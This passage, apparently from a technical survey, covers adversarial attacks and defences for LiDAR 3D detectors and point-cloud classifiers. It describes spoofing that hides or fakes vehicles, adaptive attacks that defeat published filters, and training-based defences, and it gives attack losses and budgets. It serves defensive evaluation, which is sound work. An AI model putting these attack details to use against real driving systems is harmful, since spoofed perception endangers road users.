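| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
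| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 74.1 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.54 |

At 20 degrees the removal attack defeats every detector because it deletes every point in the window. At 60 degrees it looks weaker only because it leaves 10% of the points. A vehicle that normally returns 800 points would keep about 80, more than many distant cars return on a clean scan. At 40 degrees the attack leaves 2%, or about 16 points for the same vehicle, and hides the vehicle from CenterPoint 95% of the time. The 60-degree results therefore apply to an attacker whose equipment lets some points through, and a small improvement in that equipment would raise the success rate a lot.

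Adding points to a phantom doesn't always make it more convincing. In the relative variants, CenterPoint's ASR is 0.11 with the fewest points, 0.12 in the middle setting and 0.10 with the most. In the global variants, it rises from 0.16 to 0.32. CenterPoint uses only one frame, so the phantom's motion can't explain the difference, but its distance might. A global phantom is farther away for most of the attack, where a real car would return fewer points, so the same phantom may look unusually dense there.

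The detectors that resist removal best tend to be the most vulnerable to injection. Zhang and colleagues ranked all nine detectors on robustness to removal and to injection, averaged over the six variants, and found that the two rankings were negatively correlated (R² = 0.87). They conclude that detectors with better clean scores withstand removal better but are more vulnerable to injection.

The data support a trade-off between robustness to injection and robustness to removal more strongly than they support a link between robustness and clean accuracy. DSVT scores almost five mAP points higher than CenterPoint-4f on clean scans, yet injection attacks succeed against it less often (0.37 against 0.45) and removal attacks more often (0.71 against 0.59). The number of input frames fits the results better than clean accuracy does. CenterPoint's four-frame version has an injection ASR 13 percentage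 points higher than the original's and a 60-degree removal ASR 18 points lower. The correlation also rests on fewer than nine independent cases, since MSF and PTT both start from CenterPoint-4f's proposed boxes.

A detector that reports vehicles more readily would find more half-deleted cars and accept more phantoms, so it would produce the same pattern without being especially weak to spoofing. ATLAS counts any box that overlaps enough, so a fair comparison would first set each detector's confidence threshold so that all of them raise the same number of false alarms on clean scans. The detectors would probably still accept phantoms after this adjustment, because for most detectors and injection settings at least a fifth of the reported phantoms have a confidence above 0.7. A threshold high enough to reject those would also discard many real vehicles.

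### Why mAP hides the failure

PTT scores 74.9 mAP both on clean scans and under the hardest global injection, even though half of the phantoms succeed. CenterPoint misses every target under removal at 20 degrees, but its mAP drops by only 3.3 points.

Each attack has one target, but mAP averages over every object in the dataset, so it can stay high even when many attacks succeed. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 frames with 20 real vehicles in each, and 500 of the frames also contain a phantom vehicle. If the detector accepts half of the phantoms, finds every real vehicle and makes no other mistakes, it reports 250 false boxes and 20,000 correct ones, and its precision falls only from 100% to 98.8%. Averaging over classes dilutes the effect further, because phantom vehicles don't affect the scores for pedestrians and cyclists.

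mAP is still useful as a check on training. A detector that reported nothing at all would have an injection ASR of zero, and only its clean mAP or recall would reveal the problem.

### Detectors that use earlier frames still follow the current one

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a multi-frame detector can recognize that a car has vanished between scans. They tracked the attack success rate (ASR) as attacked frames entered and left the detector's history. For CenterPoint-4f under 40-degree removal, the ASR was about 0.47 when only the current frame was attacked and about 0.9 when all four were. It fell to about 0.15 when the current frame was clean but the three earlier ones were still corrupted.

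PTT changed in the same way, from about 0.85 to 0.10 as soon as one clean frame arrived, although 31 entries in its history still came from attacked frames. The detectors recover almost immediately after an attack, but a single attacked frame is often enough to fool them. Averaging results over the whole attack hides this. The result for the first attacked frame is worth reporting separately, because the history is still clean then and should help most.

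### Does pasting objects into training scenes cause the weakness?

Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the vulnerability to injection. One is that a detector's memory amplifies a phantom once the detector has accepted it. The other, which they favour, is ground-truth sampling. This standard augmentation gives the detector more training examples by copying labelled objects from other scans and pasting them into a training scene. A pasted car may stand where the sensor could not have seen it, or the scene may still contain points behind it that a real car would have blocked. The detector learns to report the car anyway, and so may also report an injected phantom, which is likewise a set of vehicle points added to a scene.

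The evidence comes from Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT), a module added to PHiM, which is a detector that processes a scan one sector at a time. LOT estimates which parts of space should be occupied from the sectors already processed, averages that estimate with the current observation, and discards voxels with low scores before detection begins. It uses only sectors from the same scan, so errors can't build up from one scan to the next.

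Zhang and colleagues trained PHiM with and without LOT on 5% of the Waymo data and tested both versions on 20% of the attacked scans. LOT lowered the removal ASR at all six widths, though only from 0.868 to 0.823 at 60 degrees and hardly at all at 20. It raised the injection ASR in five of the six settings and lowered it slightly in the hard relative setting, from 0.282 to 0.275. The average change across all six was an increase of 2.4 percentage points. Memory across frames could not have caused this increase, so they take it as support for the ground-truth sampling explanation.

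This is weak evidence, because the experiment changed the memory module and not the augmentation. LOT also raised clean mAP from 49.0 to 54.3, and a detector that finds more real vehicles may accept more false ones however it was trained. Because LOT learns occupancy from labelled boxes, it may also learn to keep points that look like part of a vehicle. Such a filter would let through the phantoms in ATLAS, which consist of real vehicles' points.

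ATLAS is also an imperfect test of the effect. Its ray-casting deletes the points behind a phantom, since a real car would block them. This removes one of the main clues that ground-truth sampling might teach a detector to ignore, so a detector trained without pasting might also accept many of these phantoms.

*Real-Aug* (2023) offers some indirect support. It replaces the usual pasting with a method that places objects in plausible positions and orientations, and in the scenes it compares, the detector trained this way produces fewer false detections. But these are ordinary driving scenes without spoofing, so the result shows only that unrealistic pasting can cause false alarms.

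A direct test would train one detector three times: without pasted objects, with the usual pasting, and with pasted objects that block the rays behind them. The experimenter would set the three confidence thresholds to give equal recall on clean scans and then compare the injection ASRs. If the ASR stayed the same without pasting, the explanation would be wrong. Until someone runs that experiment, ground-truth sampling is a plausible cause that is easy to test, but removing it may not fix the problem.

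### What counts as a successful attack

Suppose a test has 100 target vehicles, and the detector misses 30 of them on the clean scans and 77 under attack. ATLAS divides the misses under attack by all targets, which gives an ASR of 0.77. But the attack did not cause the 30 original misses. If the detector still misses those 30 under attack, the attack hid 47 of the 70 vehicles it had found, and the ASR over those 70 is 0.67.

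The totals alone don't determine the second figure. If the detector finds 5 of the 30 originally missed vehicles in the attacked scans, then 25 of the 77 misses also occurred without the attack. The other 52 are new, which gives 52/70, or 0.74. A defender therefore needs to record the result for each target with and without the attack.

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) computes its score for vanishing objects only from objects the detector found in the unaltered input. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026), which tests camera video, similarly leaves out frames with no original detections. It counts a frame as a success only if every pedestrian in it disappears, so an attack that hides two of three pedestrians in every frame would score zero, compared with 0.67 if each pedestrian were counted separately.

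The confidence threshold matters too. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) excludes objects that the detector missed on clean scans and counts an attack as successful if the label becomes wrong or the confidence falls below 0.15. The paper argues that including the old misses inflates the ASR, but its own comparison gives this little support, since the two definitions differ by at most 0.02 on Waymo. With a threshold of 0.20, the gap reaches 0.07 for some detectors. The exclusion may matter more in tests where clean misses are common, particularly those with distant objects or a strict overlap rule.

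The required overlap can differ even between two datasets from one benchmark family. *ATLAS-nuScenes*, an anonymous release presented as part of ATLAS, applies the same twelve kinds of attack to nuScenes scans but requires an overlap of only 0.3. For a car 4.5 metres long, that allows an error of about 2.4 metres along its length, compared with 0.8 metres under the Waymo rule. The same detections would therefore give a higher injection ASR and a lower removal ASR.

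Dividing by the wrong number of frames can also distort the attack success rate (ASR). The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 labelled frames, of which the injection attacks alter 1,219. If 610 attacks succeed, the ASR is 0.50, but dividing by all 6,019 frames would give 0.10.

### Testing with attacks designed against the detector

The phantoms in ATLAS are copies of real vehicles, and the removals delete whatever lies in the window. Neither attack is optimized against the detector being tested. Optimized attacks are usually less realistic, but they can expose failures that a copied vehicle would not.

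Chandorkar and colleagues applied five attacks to four detectors on nuScenes and Waymo in July 2026. PointPillars and the newer PillarNeSt use pillars, while CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D use voxels. Three of the attacks move, add or delete points to lower the detector's confidence and the accuracy of its boxes. The fourth disrupts the features inside the network, and the fifth, LiDAttack, is a black-box attack.

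They found that moving points harmed the voxel detectors most, while adding points harmed the pillar detectors most. Their explanation is that voxel detectors rely on fine local geometry, which small shifts disturb. Pillars are coarser, so small shifts matter less, but a few added points can change the features computed for a whole column, which fits PointPillars' use of max pooling.

Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues found the reverse in *LiDAR-SHIELD* (October 2026), a testing framework that keeps the detector in its own software environment. On request, the detector returns a description of the model, predictions or gradients, so a defender can swap in the retrained detector without changing the attack code. The framework also tests segmentation networks, which label every point. For detectors, Gkillas and colleagues compared PointPillars with SECOND, a voxel detector, on KITTI and on scans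 from the CARLA driving simulator.

The reported mAP ratio is mAP under attack as a percentage of clean mAP. Subtracting it from 100 gives the relative loss, which allows a rough comparison of the two studies. The nuScenes figures are for cars only. The KITTI figures are for shifts of up to 10 centimetres and for 300 added points that could each move up to 0.5 metres.

| Study and dataset | Detector | Design | Loss from moved points | Loss from added points |
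|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandorkar and colleagues, nuScenes | CenterPoint | Voxel | 65.5% | 3.9% |
| Chandorkar and colleagues, nuScenes | FocalFormer3D | Voxel | 38.9% | 7.8% |
| Chandorkar and colleagues, nuScenes | PillarNeSt | Pillar | 20.2% | 32.2% |
| Chandorkar and colleagues, nuScenes | PointPillars | Pillar | 10.0% | 85.4% |
| Gkillas and colleagues, KITTI | SECOND | Voxel | 34.5% | 34.7% |
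| Gkillas and colleagues, KITTI | PointPillars | Pillar | 89.4% | 24.2% |

Moving points lowers PointPillars' score by 10% in one study and 89% in the other. The datasets, attacks and trained models all differ, so the cause is hard to isolate. *Adversarial robustness analysis of LiDAR-included models in autonomous driving* also finds that added points deceive voxel models more easily, which agrees with Gkillas and colleagues. Whether a detector uses pillars or voxels may not predict its weak point. A defender can't infer that weak point from the detector's design and has to measure it.

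A small loss of mAP may also mean that the attack failed to find the weakness. On KITTI, SECOND kept 65.3% of its mAP when Gkillas and colleagues let the added points move up to 0.5 metres, but 71.1% when they raised the limit to 0.7 metres. The larger limit allows every position that the smaller one does, so the strongest attack within it must do at least as much damage. The search at 0.7 metres therefore missed stronger attacks, and SECOND's true robustness at that limit is no better than the 65.3% measured at 0.5.

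Reported results for LiDAttack differ widely. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) report a success rate of up to 90% for the attack, which uses a genetic algorithm to place a few points close to a target. Chandorkar and colleagues measured drops in average precision that were typically below 2.6% and concluded that the detectors resist black-box attacks. Yet Gkillas and colleagues, using a version with 20 added points and up to 1,000 queries per target, reduced SECOND's mean average precision on KITTI from 70.4 to 52.5, a drop of about a quarter. Part of the gap between the 90% success rate and the smaller drops in precision comes from the choice of metric, since Chen and colleagues count a success whenever the confidence falls below the detector's default threshold. But that can't explain why the two precision results differ, and the small drops Chandorkar and colleagues found are poor grounds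 for calling the detectors safe.

None of these figures estimates what a spoofer could do on the road. Gkillas and colleagues did not apply the ray constraints, so many of their altered clouds lie outside the feasible set. A defender can run the same searches within that set.

Chandorkar and colleagues also measured errors that an ASR leaves out. Among objects that the detectors still found, the attacks increased errors in heading the most. A box turned by 180 degrees overlaps the correct one perfectly, so a test based on overlap would accept it, but the car's planning software might then treat an oncoming vehicle as driving away. The attacks usually harmed detection less for objects within 20 metres than for distant ones, but attacks that moved points and the attack on internal features harmed it at both ranges.

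### A test protocol

The following procedure works for the original detector and for any version trained later:

1. Choose the confidence threshold on clean scans, at a fixed number of false alarms per frame, and choose it again in the same way for the retrained detector. Otherwise a more cautious detector will look more robust to phantoms.
2. Generate the spoofed scans from the feasible set for the sensor, and save them with their random seeds. Include removals that leave 0%, 2% and 10% of the points, since small differences there change the result so much. Keep the drives separate from those used in training.
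3. Run the detector on the clean and the attacked version of every scan. For removal, record whether it found the target in each. For injection, check that it reported nothing at the phantom's position on the clean scan, where a real vehicle may already be standing.
4. Calculate the removal ASR both over all targets and over those found on clean scans. Give each ASR at overlaps of 0.3 and 0.7, with the number of targets.
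5. Report the first attacked frame separately from the later ones, and break the results down by distance and confidence. Add heading errors for objects that the detector still finds.
6. Rerun the gradient and black-box attacks against each new version of the detector, with several random starts. If a larger budget does less damage than a smaller one, improve the search before trusting either figure. Also try the clouds optimised against the old detector on the new one. If they do more harm than the new attack, the new attack is too weak.
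7. Calculate the margin of error from separate attacks and not from frames, because the 32 frames of one attack are nearly copies of each other. With three attacks in each of 195 drives, an ASR near 0.5 has a 95% margin of about 4 percentage points, or more if attacks within a drive resemble each other. A fall from 0.54 to 0.50 after training could then be chance, unless a comparison target by target shows a consistent gain.

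## Training object classifiers against moved, added and removed points

Most defences for point-cloud networks began with classifiers of single objects, such as PointNet. Liu, Yu and Su (2019) ran one of the first comparisons of these defences in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*. They trained PointNet on 16 easily distinguished classes from ModelNet40 and attacked only the clouds that it classified correctly. For adversarial training, they averaged the losses on clean clouds and on clouds altered by a single gradient step. This reduced the network's error rate under a ten-step version of the same attack from 74.2% to 37.1%.

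A simple filter did better. It removes any point whose average distance to its ten nearest neighbours is more than one standard deviation above the mean for the cloud. This cut the error rate to 16.2% without retraining, but it raised the error on clean clouds to 2.6%, compared with 0.5% for adversarial training. Liu and colleagues concluded that point-cloud classifiers are easier to defend than image classifiers.

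However, the comparison favoured the filter. The attack limited the total movement of the cloud, so it could move a few sensitive points a long way, which made them easy to find. It also used only the classifier's gradient, which includes no penalty for leaving a point far from its neighbours. An attacker who knows about the filter can add that penalty.

### How adaptive attacks defeated the filters

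Sun and colleagues showed that DUP-Net, which filters out stray points and then fills in the cloud, was far less robust than its original evaluation suggested. Under the attack used in that evaluation, which targeted only the classifier, DUP-Net kept 84.5% accuracy, close to its 86.3% on clean clouds. Their adaptive attack reduced accuracy to zero, though it moved the points about twice as far in total as the original attack. Even an ordinary PGD attack that shifted each coordinate by at most 0.01, on objects scaled to run from −1 to 1, reduced accuracy to 5.4%.

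They also attacked GvG-PointNet++, which tries to detect altered regions inside the network. For each local patch of the object, it predicts a vector to the object's centre, and it ignores the patch if the vector misses by more than a set distance. An attack on the classification loss gets no useful gradient from the ignored patches. Sun and colleagues instead maximised

$$L_{\text{adv}} = L_{\text{class}} - \beta\,L_{\text{gather}}$$

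where L_gather is the total distance by which the vectors miss the centre and β sets its weight. The second term keeps the vectors accurate while the first causes the wrong label, so the network continues to use the patches that the attacker has altered. At the smallest limit on total movement, accuracy fell from 25.2% under the original attack to 7.5%.

The opposite strategy, which ignored the label and only made the vectors miss, also worked. The network discarded so many of its features that accuracy was zero with shifts of up to 0.05 per coordinate.

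Both defences had made the gradient less useful to an attacker without making the network much more robust. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation or gradient masking, and it can make any defence look good in a test that relies on gradients.

### Adversarial training and the choice of pooling

Sun and colleagues then trained three kinds of classifier on ModelNet40 with seven PGD steps and a limit of 0.05 per coordinate. For a car 4.5 metres long, scaled to fit a unit sphere, that limit is about 13 centimetres. They tested the networks with 200 steps from a random start. The results below are for PointNet with different ways of pooling each feature over the 1,024 points.

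| Pooling | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 200-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Maximum (PointNet's default) | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Attention-weighted sum (ATT) | 73.5% | 22.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Sorting, then a weighted sum (FSPool) | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| Sorting, then a small network (DeepSym) | 82.7% | 33.6% |

With ordinary training and its default pooling, PointNet scored 88.3% on clean point clouds in the DUP-Net experiment. Adversarial training therefore lowered clean accuracy by roughly eight points, and the network still misclassified five out of six attacked objects.

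Max pooling weakens the training because only one point in 1,024 receives a gradient for each feature. Summing sends a gradient to every point, but it gives all points the same weight, which makes the network worse at telling classes apart. A few extreme values barely change the median, but using it slows the attack. Seven steps are then too few to find the most damaging cloud during training, while the 200 steps used in the test are enough.

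Sun and colleagues propose DeepSym, a pooling method that sorts each feature's values from largest to smallest and passes the sorted list through a small network that returns one number. The order of the points still doesn't affect the output, and the gradient can reach many of them. DeepSym increases PointNet's parameters by 73% and its running time by 40%. With 20 PGD steps in training instead of seven, it reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, against 18.5% for max pooling.

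A weak test would have led to the wrong choice of pooling. When Sun and colleagues attacked with a single gradient step, median pooling scored 77.6%, max pooling 72.8% and sum pooling 44.4%, but using 200 steps reversed that order. Black-box attacks also made the networks look much safer. Max pooling kept between 53% and 69% accuracy when attackers had 2,000 queries per object.

### Why training against one attack may not protect against another

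Adversarial training lowers the loss on the point clouds that the training attack finds, but doesn't directly lower it on others. In a PointNet with max pooling, adding points can't lower the pooled features, and deleting points can't raise them. Moving points can do either, but a point that can shift by only 0.05 can't produce the features of a new point on the far side of the object. Training on small shifts therefore covers few of the changes in pooled features that added or deleted points can cause.

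Training against one attack that moves points may not protect well against another. The adversarial training in the 2019 comparison roughly halved the error under an attack that could move a few points a long way, but reduced it only from 64.5% to 59.1% under an attack that moved every point by the same distance at each step. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction to a difference in how the shifts were distributed, although the single-step attack used in training may also have been too weak.

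Training on one attack can make other attacks more successful. In *3D-ANC*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PointNet on point clouds generated by an iterative gradient attack. Accuracy under that attack rose from 1.6% to 15.1%, but it fell from 65.0% to 36.3% when points were deleted and from 48.7% to 22.0% when points were added. Part of this drop may reflect a general loss of accuracy after fine-tuning.

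How much robustness transfers to other attacks also depends on the network, so a defender can't predict it for a new network without testing. Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, adversarially trained five classifiers against attacks with a limit on total point movement, then tested them against attacks that limited the movement of each coordinate and attacks that added 100 points. DGCNN, which builds its features from links between neighbouring points, improved from 7.5% to 42.6% on the per-coordinate attack and from 25.7% to 45.3% on added points. CurveNet, which groups points along curves, improved only from 0.4% to 2.2% on added points.

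### Hybrid training

Hybrid training includes several kinds of attack in the training data. In 2023, Ji, Wang and colleagues, in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, set it up as follows:

1. Divide the training objects in each class into three equal parts.
2. In one part, move the points with PGD by up to 0.20 per coordinate.
3. In another, add 200 points and optimise their positions, starting from points that determine the pooled features.
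4. In the remaining part, delete the 300 points that contribute most to the classification.
5. Add all the altered clouds to the clean training data and train the classifier.

The min-max formulation allows any one of the three kinds of change, so each update would run every attack on every cloud and train on the most damaging result. Dividing the objects among the attacks requires a third as many attack runs, but the network sees each object under only one attack. If the experimenter doesn't recompute the altered clouds as the network changes, the network can learn to classify those particular clouds and remain vulnerable to new ones computed against its current parameters.

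Ji and colleagues tested eight classifiers against 11 attacks, which could add up to 100 points, remove up to 200, or move points by up to 0.16 per coordinate. The PointNet results show where hybrid training helps. The last column gives results for hybrid training combined with an outlier filter and a network that reconstructs the object's surface.

| Attack | Used in hybrid training | No defence | Outlier filter | Hybrid training | All three defences |
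|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | – | 87.6% | 87.0% | 88.6% | 87.4% |
| PGD on existing points | Yes | 34.3% | 42.1% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| Deleted points | Yes | 59.6% | 57.9% | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| Added points | Yes | 71.8% | 86.1% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| Shifts along the surface (SIA) | No | 31.4% | 63.2% | 53.1% | 76.3% |
| Local shifts (L3A) | No | 45.4% | 63.7% | 50.3% | 75.0% |
| Shifts that keep points near neighbours (KNN) | No | 45.1% | 80.1% | 64.7% | 85.5% |

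Hybrid training does clearly better than the filter against PGD and deleted points, both of which it includes, and slightly worse against added points. It does much worse than the filter against the three attacks in the table that it does not include, even though all three move points and the training included moved points. Training on added, moved and deleted points is therefore not enough, because the direction and pattern of the movement also matter.

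The 80.2% under PGD is far higher than the 16.1% that Sun and colleagues measured for an adversarially trained PointNet, even though their limit was less than a third as large. The training differed, but the main reason for the gap is probably the attacker's access to the model. Ji and colleagues computed every attack on a separate, undefended PointNet and then applied the altered clouds to the defended classifiers. They argue, reasonably, that real attackers seldom have a model's parameters. But an attacker who suspects hybrid training can train a surrogate the same way, and this benchmark doesn't include that attack. The filter's results are even less reliable, because an adaptive attack easily defeated DUP-Net.

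Some of the published averages are also unreliable. A summary table lists hybrid training at 76.26% under the surface attack, but the full results give 53.08% and list 76.26% for the combined defence. For four of the eight classifiers, hybrid training and a different defence, IF-Defense, have accuracies under two attacks that are identical to two decimal places. This looks like a copying error, so the overall average of 79.35% for hybrid training is best not used.

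### Self-supervised pretraining

Adversarial training has to make the network reliable in a neighbourhood around each object, but ModelNet40 has only 9,843 training objects. Self-supervised learning can provide additional training targets derived from the point clouds themselves. For example, a network can be trained on objects cut into shuffled blocks to predict each block's original position. The learned parameters then initialise adversarial training on the class labels. Sun, Cao and colleagues combined self-supervised tasks with adversarial training in *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions* (2021).

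The adversarial part is probably essential. Huang and colleagues tested CAP, a defence based on contrastive learning, a self-supervised method that trains the network to produce similar features for related point clouds. CAP raised average accuracy under five attacks from 39.5% to 43.3% for PointNet and from 27.2% to 38.2% for DGCNN, but lowered it from 47.5% to 45.3% for PCT, a transformer. Experiments that test whether pretraining improves adversarial training should use the same total computation with and without pretraining, since the version without it could use the extra computation for more PGD steps.

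### APC: correcting the cloud before classification

*APC* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a small network to undo the attack. For each point, the network uses features of the nearest neighbours and of the whole object to predict a correction, which it adds to the point's coordinates. The network trains on pairs of clean clouds and attacked versions of them. The loss combines the classification error on the corrected cloud, the distance between the corrected and clean points, and the difference between the classifier's features for the two clouds.

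Jung and colleagues used a form of hybrid training with three attacks: one keeps moved points near their neighbours, one hides the movement in geometrically complex areas, and one deletes points. They tested three classifiers against 11 attacks. With PointNet on ModelNet40, average accuracy under attack rose from 6.0% to 84.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.6%. Part of the gain came from the variety of training attacks. With the amount of training data fixed, average accuracy under attack was 75.5% after training with one attack, 82.2% with two and 84.7% with three.

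APC is also small and fast, with 0.2 million parameters and a running time of 2 milliseconds per object. It can protect a classifier it wasn't trained with, though less reliably than Jung and colleagues suggest. An APC trained with PointNet++ and then used to protect PointNet reached 77.2%, below the 80.6% of IF-Defense, which repairs each cloud by slow optimisation.

The larger problem is that the attacks in the main experiments target the classifier alone, without APC in front of it. Jung and colleagues call this setting white-box, but the attacks do not adapt to the defense. In the same test, DUP-Net averages 72.3% accuracy with PointNet, although the 2020 adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Their adversarially trained PointNet scores 85.9% on clean clouds and 85.8% under PGD. A drop of 0.1 percentage points is hard to believe for a white-box attack on that network, and would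 make more sense if they had generated the attack against the original PointNet.

An adaptive test of APC would be fairly simple. An attacker can pass gradients through the correction step because it is an ordinary neural network, and can handle the outlier filter that Jung and colleagues place before it with the method already used on DUP-Net. Until someone reports such a test, APC's accuracy is known only against attackers who are unaware of the defense (84.7%).

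### 3D-ANC: separating the classes

3D-ANC changes how the classifier learns its features and uses no attacked clouds in training. Huang and colleagues replace the final layer with a set of class vectors that all have the same angle between them. For K classes, the cosine of that angle is

$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

which for 40 classes gives about 91.5 degrees. This is the largest angle that all pairs can share. The network may rotate the whole set during training but can't change the angles. One loss pulls each object's features towards the vector for its class. After ten epochs, a second loss also pulls them towards the average for their class and away from the nearest other class, which matters for pairs such as desks and tables. At test time, an outlier filter cleans the cloud first.

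Huang and colleagues tested nine attacks. Training raised DGCNN's average accuracy on the five standard attacks from 27.2% to 80.9%, and its clean accuracy from 88.9% to 90.9%. The four attacks that try to preserve the object's shape reduced accuracy more. Under one of them, which restricts the direction in which points move, accuracy was 28.4% for DGCNN and 24.6% for PCT.

The paper reports no adaptive attack, which matters because the fixed class vectors alone raised PointNet's accuracy under an iterative gradient attack from 1.6% to 78.5%. This change to the last layer and its loss may have separated the classes so well that small shifts no longer change the prediction. It may also have made the usual attack loss a poor guide to the vulnerable directions. An attacker could test this by moving an object's features towards another class's vector, and by raising the limit on how far points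 can move until accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy stayed high with no limit, the attack would be flawed.

### Manifold-aligned regularisation

Alonso and colleagues also train without attacked clouds. Their method, MAPR, gives the classifier extra inputs that describe the surface around each point, including an estimate of curvature and averages over neighbourhoods of increasing size. During training it makes a second copy X′ of each cloud X with a small random rotation and some noise, then minimises

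$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\frac{D\big(f(X),\,f(X')\big)}{\lVert \Phi(X)-\Phi(X')\rVert^2 + c}$$

Here f gives the predicted class probabilities, D measures how much they differ between the two copies, Φ is the set of extra inputs, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is large when the prediction changes a lot but the local shape hardly changes. Training takes 2 to 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, which is far less time than PGD with many steps takes.

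Across eight attacks on ModelNet40, MAPR raised the average accuracy of all five classifiers, by a mean of 20 percentage points. It also beat adversarial training on four of the five, but that baseline was weak because the attack it trained on did little harm. An ordinary PointNet kept 80.0% accuracy under the PGD attack with a limit on total movement. Training against a stronger attack would have been a fairer comparison.

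None of the eight attacks was designed around MAPR, and the results contain a sign of gradient masking. One of the attacks averages gradients from several surrogate models, so it should usually be weaker than PGD on the target itself. For DGCNN and PointMLP, a newer classifier, that holds with ordinary training and with adversarial training. With MAPR the order reverses:

| Classifier and training | Accuracy under PGD on the target | Accuracy under the surrogate attack |
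|---|---|---|
| DGCNN, ordinary | 7.5% | 39.2% |
| DGCNN, adversarial | 42.6% | 50.9% |
| DGCNN, MAPR | 50.2% | 47.2% |
| PointMLP, ordinary | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| PointMLP, adversarial | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| PointMLP, MAPR | 55.8% | 50.9% |

MAPR still improves accuracy under the surrogate attack, so some of the gain is probably real. But the target's own gradients are now less useful for attacking it than gradients from other models. One possible cause is the extra inputs, which depend on each point's neighbours and change abruptly when those neighbours change. An adaptive attack would have to account for this, for example by replacing the neighbour selection with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

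The average accuracies for APC, 3D-ANC and MAPR can't be used to rank the three methods, because the attacks in their tests differ greatly in strength. Undefended PointNet averages 6.0% in APC's test, 39.5% on the five standard attacks in 3D-ANC's, and 37.9% in MAPR's. The adversarially trained PointNet with DeepSym scores much lower than any of the defended averages for PointNet, but its score is more trustworthy for a defender because it comes from 200 PGD steps against the defended network itself. Certified classifiers avoid the dependence on particular attacks because they come with a proven limit on what any attack can do.

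### What does not carry over to driving scans

ModelNet40 objects are complete, centred and dense, and have no background. Each of these properties makes a classifier easier to defend than it would be on the road.

If an attacker alters one side of a complete object, the other sides still show its shape, but a road scan captures only the side facing the sensor. A network such as APC, which learns to restore complete objects, might treat the missing side as damage. A defender would have to retrain the network on partial scans, and it would then have less undamaged surface to work from.

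Because each object is centred and scaled, the same attack limit corresponds to different physical distances on different objects. A shift of 0.05 is about 13 centimetres on a car but only 4 or 5 centimetres on a pedestrian, while a spoofer's range error doesn't depend on what the laser hits. Scaling also assumes that the object has already been cut out of the scan. The attacks in these experiments alter the cloud after that step, so the results don't cover attacks that make the system cut out the wrong points or miss the object entirely.

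Density affects deletion most. Removing 200 of 1,024 points leaves about 80% of the object, while the laser attacks measured on real sensors removed more than 90% of the points in a window. Density is also a problem for outlier filters, because a filter with a single threshold for the whole scan would tend to delete distant cars. With the hypothetical scanner described earlier, neighbouring points are about 3.5 centimetres apart horizontally at 10 metres and 17 centimetres at 50 metres.

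The lack of background matters even more, because a classifier must always choose one of its classes and cannot answer that nothing is there. These tests therefore can't measure whether an attack creates a phantom object or makes a car disappear into the road behind it. Real scans with clutter and missing parts are harder even for classification. On the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, a set of scanned real objects, PointNet++ with MAPR scored 16.1% under the per-coordinate PGD attack, compared with 61.8% on ModelNet40. Its clean accuracy fell much less, from 90.2% on ModelNet40 to 74.6% on ScanObjectNN.

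The pooling result is more likely to be useful in a detector, since PointPillars also uses max pooling. The benefit may be smaller there because a pillar holds at most 100 points, and often only a few, so max pooling leaves fewer of them without a gradient than in a classifier that takes 1,024 points. Sun and colleagues tested only classifiers, so a defender would have to train PointPillars with both kinds of pooling to measure the benefit.

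## Adversarial training of a full 3D detector

Adversarial training uses the same min-max loop for a detector as for a classifier. But a detector's loss covers thousands of candidate boxes, and most detectors first group the points into voxels or pillars. Both factors make damaging attacks harder to find during training, and a detector trained on weak attacks may seem robust but fail against stronger ones.

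### The training loop

One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled scans and apply the usual augmentations, such as flips and pasted objects.
2. Hold the detector's parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to every point's coordinates.
3. Move, delete or add points to raise that loss, then bring the scan back into the feasible set.
4. Sort the altered points into voxels again, and repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as the computing budget allows.
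5. Run the detector on the clean and altered scans, combine the two losses, and update the parameters once.

The attack loss in step 2 can differ from the training loss. A defender who cares most about missed cars could raise the classification loss and leave out the box loss. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) raised the whole detection loss when they tested eight detectors in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*.

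The usual class loss is a poor guide for an attacker. PointPillars and many other detectors use the focal loss,

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\alpha\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\log p$$

where p is the predicted probability of the correct class, α is 0.25 and γ is 2. The factor (1 − p)² shrinks the loss on objects that the detector already recognises. For a car with p = 0.95, the gradient with respect to the network's raw score is about 800 times smaller than for a car with p = 0.5. With ordinary cross-entropy, it would be only ten times smaller. An attack that scales its shifts by the size of the gradient will therefore concentrate on objects that the detector was already close to missing. Using cross-entropy as the attack loss, or only the sign of each gradient, reduces this problem.

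To move points, Zhang, Hou and Yuan took 40 gradient steps and kept each point within a set distance of its original position, at most 10 centimetres. To delete points, they scored each one by the length of its gradient and removed up to 2% of the scan over ten rounds, starting with the highest-scoring points. They recomputed the scores after every round because deleting one point changes how much the others matter. To add points, they copied the highest-scoring ones and shifted the copies to raise the loss, with a penalty on the Chamfer distance from the original scan. They added 164 points to each KITTI scan and 500 to each Waymo scan.

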